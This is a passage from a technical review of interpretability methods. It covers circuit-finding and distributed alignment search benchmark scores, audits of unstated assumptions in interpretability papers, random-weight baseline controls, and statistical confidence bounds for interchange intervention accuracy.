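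One part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues measure how far each circuit's logit difference is from the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes, so 0 is best. A version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps did best overall, scoring 0.01 to 0.04 on the indirect-object task, where random circuits scored about 0.7. Exact patching of connections, which attribution patching is meant to approximate, scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples, because it is slow, and that the effects of changing connections one at a time don't predict well what happens when many change together.

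The other part tests where a variable is. For the multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. The source question can differ from the base question in the correct option's position and in the letters used. If a site holds the position, the swap should make the model output the letter that the base question has at the source's correct position. If the site holds the letter, the model should output the source's correct letter.

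For neurons and autoencoder features, the researchers trained a mask that selects which ones to swap. DAS learns the directions themselves. These are the IIA percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable | DAS subspace | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, color questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
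| Letter of the answer, color questions | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Letter of the answer, science questions | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Whether to carry a one in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
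| City's language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

In every row, DAS has the highest average and autoencoder features do worse than neurons. But DAS has an advantage because it is the only method here that can shape its units to fit the algorithm, while the masks can only select existing units. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fairer, since both use the same kind of mask. The neurons' better scores are still surprising, because the neurons here are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes have no special role. These scores don't mean that a concept is located in a few neurons, though, since a mask can select many coordinates at once.

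The pattern has exceptions. For carrying in Gemma, the best layer reached 44% with autoencoder features, 43% with neurons and 35% with DAS. Mueller and colleagues consider all of Gemma's results on this task to be at chance. The model may not carry ones at all, or it may represent the carry non-linearly. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the score is a squared error, so lower is better. DAS barely beat neurons at finding the repeated name's position (2.20 versus 2.22), but its lead was larger for the name itself (2.08 versus 2.35).

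In half of the city tests, the prompt asks about a different attribute from the one the researchers swap, so the answer should stay the same. A swap that never had any effect would therefore score about 50%, which makes 64% for a city's country a modest result. *PLOT* (2026) criticises mixing the two kinds of test pair for this reason. It separately tests pairs where the variable changes and pairs where it doesn't, although its main accuracies are averages over both.

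### Results submitted since

A 2025 workshop turned Mueller and colleagues' open benchmark into a competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that only one team entered methods for locating variables. Both of its methods add non-linear functions to DAS during training. The simpler one raised average IIA in Llama from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country and from 63% to 72% for its language. It brought no gain for carrying, at 53% compared with 54%.

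Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests. The simpler method did about as well as the more flexible one on the city questions, so extra flexibility alone doesn't seem to raise the score. But nobody can tell from the benchmark scores whether a map learned the variable or found it, and Arad and colleagues ask for further controls.

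Three teams entered methods for finding circuits and improved the scores by combining several rankings of connections or by dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples. The gains over the best earlier methods were mostly small because many of those methods' scores were already close to 0. Without an algorithm, Muratore and Mathis's 2026 method matches DAS but doesn't clearly beat it.

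### Assumptions that papers leave out

The last column of the comparison table lists conditions that researchers often leave unstated. Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuits, patching, causal abstraction, autoencoders and probing, including the studies by Wang, Makelov and Wu and their colleagues. They looked for a statement of the conditions under which each causal claim would follow from the evidence:

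| What Lin and Liu looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section that states the assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could have refuted one of them | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A good score offered in place of the assumptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The scores in the last row include the faithfulness of a circuit and the accuracy of an alignment. Lin and Liu argue that a high IIA, for example, doesn't show whether the search found a map the network really follows. A patching effect may pass through a pathway that is normally dormant, and a null result from ablation may mean that the network spreads the concept over many units. The two papers that distinguished scores from assumptions, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, both set out to criticise existing methods.

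In a larger check, two people classified 30 papers. They found no section on assumptions in any of them, and between 19 and 26 papers offered a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But they saw only abstracts and basic details, and a section on assumptions would normally be in the main text, so finding none is weak evidence. They also agreed only slightly better than chance about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The ten-paper audit used full texts, but Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person classified them. It shows a gap in some prominent work but can't establish how common the gap is.

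Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the kind of evidence they need, using Pearl's three levels of causal question. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Question | What the evidence can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Do some activations go along with refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
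| Does changing the activations change refusal? | The change affects refusal in the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
| For this prompt, which got past the model's safeguards, what change would have caused a refusal? | A particular change would have caused it on this run | The same change works on other prompts |

By this standard, an ablation study shows that removing a circuit changes behaviour on the prompts tested, but it doesn't establish the common conclusion that the circuit is the key mediator. Joshi and colleagues consider most claims about the third kind of question unverifiable without additional supervision. However, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with any chosen activation and see what would have happened. Claims about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had recognised the harm, are harder to verify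 because nobody knows in advance which activations correspond to that change.

They also explain why more data of the same kind may not help. If sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's examples, no analysis of those examples can separate them. The contrast set for the two-neuron network had the same problem because it contained only 00 and 11.

### Testing the method on a random network

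In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested thousands of locations without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

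The paper's demonstration uses a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some combinations of layer and principal component correlate with sentiment at the usual significance threshold, though correcting for the number of tests would remove this result. But a simple probe also predicts sentiment better than chance, because even a random network passes on information about which words it received. This effect is real, so correcting for chance isn't enough, and the right comparison is between the trained network and the same architecture with random weights.

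Some of the earlier studies made this comparison, including Vig and colleagues' work on gender bias and the Boundless DAS study, where transfer tests showed that the random model's matches were accidental. The control matters most for methods that search, because the more maps a researcher can try, the more likely one is to work on a random network.

A researcher can compare the trained network with one that has random weights, but can also randomise a single block, rotate the activations at random, or use a partly trained checkpoint. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such tests a low bar, because they don't help when several explanations fit the trained network. Probes and autoencoders have this problem because the data don't rule out enough explanations, and restricting the allowed explanations can help. For causal methods, the problem is instead that a network may actually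 contain several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour on their own. Researchers then need more varied interventions to tell which one it relies on and when.

### Statistical guarantees for interventions

Even with a good baseline, an IIA score is an estimate from a limited number of swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* adds confidence intervals to such scores. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and then draws both at random. With n independent swaps, the true IIA lies within

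√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. A margin of 5 percentage points then takes 738 swaps, and a margin of 1 point takes 18,445. MIB's test sets for the color questions contain 50 examples each, and with 50 independent swaps the margin is 19 points. This formula is cautious, especially for scores near 0% or 100%, but small differences between methods on that task could easily be due to chance.

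The formula also assumes that the researcher fixed n in advance. Someone who checks the score after every hundred swaps and stops when it looks good is more likely to be misled. The paper therefore gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in the paper's experiments. The paper also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that are likely to fail, reweighting the results so that the average still refers to the original claim. Anyone who tests many components and reports the best one needs a stricter δ, for example δ divided by the number of components.

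One experiment simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping the 256 of its 512 hidden units that varied most. It then swapped some of the remaining units between images and compared the simplified network's answers with the original's. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 swaps were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time. An IIA therefore gives little information about how well an explanation holds unless the swaps are described.

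The guarantee covers only the score, not the explanation. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, restoring 3 name mover heads recovered 96.4% of the logit difference on average, and restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Both passed a 90% threshold after just over 100 prompts. The smaller circuit's high score is expected, because restoring these late heads also restores the results of the earlier heads that feed them.
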